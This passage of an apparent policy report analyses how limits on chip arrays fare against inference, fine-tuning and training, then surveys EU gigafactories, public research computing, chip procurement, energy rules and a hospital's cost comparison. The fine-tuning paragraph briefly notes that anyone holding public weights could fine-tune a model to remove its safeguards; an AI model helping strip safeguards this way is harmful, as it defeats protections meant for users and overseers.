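Efficient local chips and dispersed training both make counting arrays less effective as a limit, because people can do more with machines that are below the threshold or far apart. The size of this effect depends on the use. The table is based on the assumption that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

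| Training job | Operations | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 757 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Model A on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 hours | 23 minutes |
| A run like Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.4 years | 19 days |
| A run like Marin | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 12.5 years | 97 days |
| A run like Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 53 years |

**Inference** is the first workload that these limits fail to restrict, and for many purposes they already do. A few workstation cards, far below every threshold here, can run Model B for an office. Even large services fit under the November limit. In servers of eight, 757 H200s can hold about 74,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens with Model A at once. If each person used it for ten minutes a day, spread evenly, that would serve over 10 million people. Real demand has peaks, and agents use far more, but a customer below the limit could still serve a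 medium-sized country's casual users.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to retrain all of Model A's parameters, and can do so in less than a day. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need less memory. Once a model's parameters were public, someone could use either approach to remove its safeguards, and an array limit would not stop them.

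Reinforcement learning lies between fine-tuning and full training, because scattered machines can do most of the work but large runs still need many chips.

**Frontier training** would be the last activity to escape the limit. At the November limit, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 53 years. DeepSeek's V3 is more worrying. Its technical report says training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s, so 757 H200s could train it in about five months. V3 was close to the frontier when it came out in December 2024. Better training methods will bring the training times of other models into the same range. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, the 53 years for a model like Grok 4 would shrink to ten months within four years, although by then such a model would be far behind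 the leaders.

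## Using public money and standards to widen access to computing

A government that wants less dependence on a few large centres can pay for computing, support designs that need smaller arrays, or set rules on purchasing and electricity. No single measure changes all four kinds of centralisation, and only support for new chips is likely to add chip suppliers.

| Measure | Where the machines stand | Who owns them | Who supplies the chips | Who controls the models |
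|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | More in Europe, but on very large sites | More European owners | No change | Slightly more developers |
| Public research machines | A few more sites | Universities and the state | Little change | More developers, if users publish their models |
| Vouchers for cloud computing | No change | No change | No change | Slightly more developers |
| Support for new chips | No direct change | No direct change | Possibly more suppliers, after some years | No direct change |
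| Buying air-cooled systems for open-weight models | Many small sites | The users | Little change if the chips are GPUs | The users, for the versions they hold |
| Energy rules and building limits | Other regions | No change | No change | No change |

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU plans seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that private consortia would build and run with public support. *Tender Specifications* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, sets their minimum sizes in H100-equivalents.

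| | Medium (four planned) | Large (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in both phases | up to €500 million | up to €1 billion |

Each site should cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU will pay for computing time over about five years, up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, rather than buy the chips. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium finances the rest.

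The programme would add a good deal of computing in Europe. At full size, the seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents and 930 MW. That is about the same power as Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest American site, but only a little over half its computing capacity.

The rules also favour big sites. A consortium may spread its machines over several countries, but one site must have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. Chip design doesn't require a site that large, since recent inference services run on groups of 4 to 32 chips. The minimum power requirement also looks high. By TPP, a Vera Rubin GPU equals almost nine H100s, so 75,000 H100-equivalents would fit in about 118 racks. Even at 200 kW each, those racks would draw only 24 MW, a fifth of the minimum. A bidder may propose less power but has to justify it.

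The tender is stricter on ownership. A company under European control must lead each consortium, and staff in the EU must run the core systems. But American cloud companies may be major customers and run their share of the capacity largely outside the sovereignty conditions. Each consortium must have European software working within four years of opening, though European chips are optional. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to hardware.

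Money and timing are both uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the firm commitment at about €1 billion, and the EU's second-phase money depends on its next long-term budget. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that 18 of the 27 governments have pledged about €3 billion in total and the other nine have pledged nothing. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget and preferred to expand AI computing flexibly rather than reserve a large amount in advance.

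Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids to build AI gigafactories, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had extended it after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for contracts this large often submit at the last moment. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told ECO that governments had asked for time to arrange the financing (*Comisária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). An earlier call for interest drew 77 proposals when the Commission had expected four or five.

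EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), updated on 5 November, sets deadlines of 3 December 2026 for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. El Derecho later reported that the deadline for large sites had been extended again, to 30 December. The Commission wants to choose the winners in early 2027. Winners then have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites, so some may not be running until late 2028.

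### Why utilisation decides their value

If a large site costs €4.5 billion and its 100,000 H100-equivalents last five years, it provides 4.4 billion chip-hours at about €1 each before running costs. If customers use only 40% of those hours, each hour used costs about €2.60.

In *From Chips to Grids*, a study for the think tank interface, Nowicka (2026) considers low utilisation of the gigafactories likely. A single AI developer can keep an array busy with long training runs, but Mistral is the only European company that trains near the frontier, and it has arranged its own computing. The gigafactories would therefore mostly serve companies, universities and public bodies whose demand comes in bursts. The study cites utilisation of 35–45% for such shared sites. Guaranteed access lowers utilisation further, because operators are less free to run other work on reserved chips that a public body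 may need at any moment.

The study's claim that a site at 40% utilisation uses close to its full power is probably too pessimistic for inference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a B200 drew less than a third as much power with one request as with 64. A half-empty site still uses more energy per answer than a full one, but its total consumption should be noticeably lower.

Nowicka recommends that operators publish their utilisation and eventually meet a minimum. If utilisation were measured by arithmetic, the minimum would penalise inference and favour training, even at a site meant to serve hospitals and small companies, because decode uses so little of a chip's arithmetic speed. Hours in use and tokens per kilowatt-hour for a named model would be fairer measures.

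### What European grids can bear

A site with 100,000 GPUs draws about 150 MW for computing and more than 200 MW with cooling and other overheads, according to interface. In the main data-centre cities (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin), the average wait for a new site's grid connection is seven to ten years. A gigafactory that has to open within 18 months therefore needs a site that already has a connection or will have one soon.

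Data centres also reserve far more grid capacity than they use. On average, European data centres use 44% of the capacity they contract for, and those in Ireland use 34%. The grid operator has to keep the rest available, and other electricity customers help pay for it.

Sites that can temporarily cut their power use could ease the shortage. In a British trial, an AI array cut its power use by 10–40% for ten hours while keeping 99% of its performance on the most urgent work. Inference sites have less flexibility to offer, because a service that answers people live can't pause as easily as training can. The study suggests that smaller inference sites, sized to the local grid, could avoid some of the need for new power lines. This proposal is reasoned but untested, though it suits the small arrays that inference now needs much better than the gigafactory rules do.

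### British and American research machines

Britain and the United States are spending public money mainly on access for researchers. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that the first stage of the British programme cost £250 million and centred on two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government has promised over £1 billion more to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030. Consultants have just published a first evaluation, but it covers only the set-up and early operation, so it is too soon to know what effect the machines have had. A separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh should enter service in early 2028, according to its operator, EPCC (2026).

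The American programme, the National AI Research Resource, connects researchers with computing that public centres and companies already run, so it widens access quickly but barely changes who owns the machines. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* reports that the programme's pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, with more than 25 business and nonprofit partners. Supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will now run the programme as a permanent service.

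Either programme could also loosen control over models if researchers use the machines to train open-weight ones. A run like Marin takes about 1.75 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At the €1 to €2.60 per hour calculated for a gigafactory, it would cost roughly €2–5 million, not counting staff, electricity and failed attempts. A run like Grok 4 would cost 200 times as much, or €360–900 million. Public programmes can therefore fund useful open-weight models fairly cheaply, but keeping up with the frontier would use up entire national programme budgets.

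### When public buyers strengthen the market leaders

In *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Vipra (2025) warn that public computing can entrench the companies it was meant to offer an alternative to. A public centre that wants leading chips has to buy from a very concentrated market. Its staff and users then learn the supplier's software, such as Nvidia's CUDA, which makes it harder to switch suppliers later. Large technology companies may also use the public machines and keep the profits.

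The warning draws on policy documents, two expert roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, so it identifies a risk without measuring its size. The Commission's letters of intent with three American chip companies fit the warning well. But the gigafactories' 600,000 H100-equivalents would be under 3% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone, too little to strengthen Nvidia much or give Europe much bargaining power.

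Vouchers for cloud computing carry the same risk more directly, because the money goes to existing suppliers. India, for example, subsidises approved researchers and organisations that rent AI chips, which is quick and needs no new building. India and China have also tried networks of smaller data centres, which spread computing across more sites. Davies and Vipra point out that such networks have yet to be proven at national scale with very large investments, and that they do not affect chip design or manufacturing.

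The report's remedies include reserving part of each public centre for hardware from smaller firms, buying modular systems that follow open standards, and asking users to publish their results and models. However, mixed chips are hard to connect and program, and a public buyer can choose badly. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer uses only ordinary processors, and some interviewees now think that was the wrong choice because it suits AI research poorly.

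### Paying for other chips

Britain has gone furthest in testing alternatives. Its Scaling Inference Lab lets young companies connect new hardware to complete racks and compare it with commercial systems. The public research agency ARIA committed £50 million and the government added more than £20 million, according to Kao Data (2026), whose Harlow site will host the lab. Five arrays should be running by early 2027.

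One of the first new designs is a server from Lumai (2026), which calculates with light. The company says it could cut data-centre power use by 90%. The lab can test this claim independently on real workloads, which a public buyer needs before placing an order. But the lab tests equipment for data-centre racks, so even complete success might give large centres cheaper machines without moving any work out of them.

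The British government also plans to buy a supercomputer with British chips for about $1 billion, according to ServerNews' *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами* (2026). An order of that size could keep a chip company independent for years, whereas a grant may only help it reach the point where a larger company buys it, as AMD bought Taalas. techUK's *Budget Bytes* lists smaller sums in the autumn 2026 budget: £80 million for buying research and development from British companies and about £20 million for a chip design academy. The EU has funded work on much smaller devices, including the CONVOLVE chip, but none of these devices can yet run a large language model.

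Public purchasing can help local systems without favouring one chip design. A hospital could specify in its tender an open-weight model, the number of simultaneous users, the speed for each user and the maximum energy per answer. It could also require the system to work in an air-cooled rack of 20 to 30 kW, which many server rooms can already support. GPUs, workstation cards and newer designs such as Axelera's could all compete. If the hospital instead specified a number of H100-equivalents, it would be measuring arithmetic performance and would overlook a chip whose strength is fast memory.

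### Do energy rules favour smaller machines?

The EU requires data centres above 500 kW to report 18 figures a year, including energy, water and waste heat. Three or four NVL72 racks exceed that threshold, while most company server rooms do not. Only 36% of covered sites reported in the first round, according to the think tank interface. Reporting costs little compared with the hardware, so it is unlikely to move any computing to smaller machines.

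Efficiency standards could work against small sites. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Good liquid-cooled sites reach 1.05 to 1.15, while traditional air-cooled ones are between 1.4 and 1.8. Nowicka cites EU targets that include a value below 1.3 from 2027. An ordinary server room would miss that target, so a government that wants small sites has to exempt them or set a separate standard.

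Higher electricity prices wouldn't help local devices much either, since a device that serves one person usually uses more energy per answer than a busy array.

Limits on grid connections are different, because a desktop or a single rack needs no new power line. Dublin has in effect stopped new connections for data centres until 2028, and Frankfurt and the Netherlands until at least 2030. But so far developers seem to have gone elsewhere. Mistral chose Sweden for a €1.2 billion project because of its cheap, mostly low-carbon electricity. OpenAI paused a British project in April 2026, citing energy costs and uncertain regulation. Most inference can move too, because distance adds only milliseconds to an answer that takes seconds to write, although interface argues that inference must stay close to its users.

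American voters have begun to limit data centres. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. A local ban protects residents from effects they object to, such as noise or higher bills, but the developer can apply in the next county. The votes are too recent to show where the projects will go. Computing capacity would become scarce only if such limits covered most suitable places, and the higher price of renting it would then make owning a small system more attractive.

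### A health service chooses

Suppose a health service with 20,000 staff wants to use Model A to summarise notes and draft letters. It can rent the model from a cloud provider, run it in two air-cooled server rooms or give staff desktops that run it alone. The comparison uses these assumptions:

- Staff make ten requests each per day, or 200,000 in total, all year round.
- A request has a prompt of 3,500 tokens and an answer of 500.
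- The busiest hour brings 15% of the day's requests, or 8.3 per second.
- Servers reach a third of their theoretical speed.
- Hardware lasts five years, electricity costs €0.20 per kWh, and a euro equals a dollar.

**Server rooms.** A server with eight H100s can do up to 15,832 trillion operations per second when reading prompts, or write about 17,000 tokens per second. In the busiest hour, the prompts need 8.3 × 3,500 × 140 billion, or about 4,080 trillion operations per second. The answers need about 4,170 tokens per second. At full speed, each task would take about a quarter of one server, so at a third of that speed the two together need 1.5 servers. With two servers in each room, either room can carry the whole load if the other fails. Two servers are rated at about 20 kW, which one air-cooled rack can handle.

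The four servers are switched on for a combined 96 hours a day but spend only about 10 of those hours handling requests. They draw 6 kW while working and, by Leitch's figure, 2.5 kW while idle, so they use 275 kWh a day. Cooling and other losses, at a power usage effectiveness of 1.6, raise this to 440 kWh, or 2.2 Wh per answer.

interface gives €40,000 as the top price of an accelerator. Adding an assumed €80,000 per server for the other parts brings the hardware to €1.6 million, or €320,000 a year. With an assumed €400,000 for engineers and €32,000 for electricity, the rooms cost about €750,000 a year.

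In the cloud, the service's 292 billion tokens a year would cost about €117,000 at $0.40 per million, Mozilla's estimate for performance comparable to GPT-4. A busy provider needs the same 60 kWh a day for the computation itself. If its building and spare capacity add another 50%, each answer takes about 0.5 Wh.

Because shifts share computers, this estimate assumes 10,000 desktops, each with an M4 Max and 128 GB of memory and each costing €3,000 more than an ordinary PC. The extra cost would be €30 million, or €6 million a year over five years. Reading a prompt takes at least 25 seconds, and writing the answer takes another 64. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results suggest a power draw of 170 to 295 W, so each answer would use 4 to 7 Wh. Together, the desktops would have 500 times as much memory as the four servers' accelerators.

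| | Cloud | Two server rooms | Desktops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €0.12 million | €0.75 million | €6 million |
| Energy per answer | about 0.5 Wh | about 2.2 Wh | 4–7 Wh |
| Time for a full answer | depends on the provider | about 13 seconds in the busiest hour | at least 89 seconds |
| Where patient records go | to the provider | stay with the health service | stay with the health service |

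On cost alone, the health service should rent, and several of the assumptions hardly affect that conclusion. If the servers reached only a fifth of their theoretical speed, each room would need a third server, and the yearly cost would rise by about €160,000. If the health service already employed the engineers, the rooms would still cost three times as much as the cloud.

The server rooms are cheaper than paying a provider if the provider charges more than about €2.60 per million tokens. A contract that reserves machines for one customer and keeps patient records in the country could cost that much. If the law or the health service's own rules forbid sending records to a provider, the server rooms are the better choice whatever the provider charges.

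Heavier use could also change the answer. Suppose the idle servers ran work at night that can wait, such as sorting old records, and total use rose sevenfold. The cloud bill would reach about €820,000, while the rooms would cost about €780,000, because they would need more electricity but no more servers. If a room failed, the night work could stop until engineers repaired the room.

Desktops are worse on cost, energy and speed for Model A. But a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes about 4 GB, which many ordinary PCs can hold. If it wrote good enough letters, the health service could run it on computers it already owns, and a remote clinic could keep using it when the network was down.
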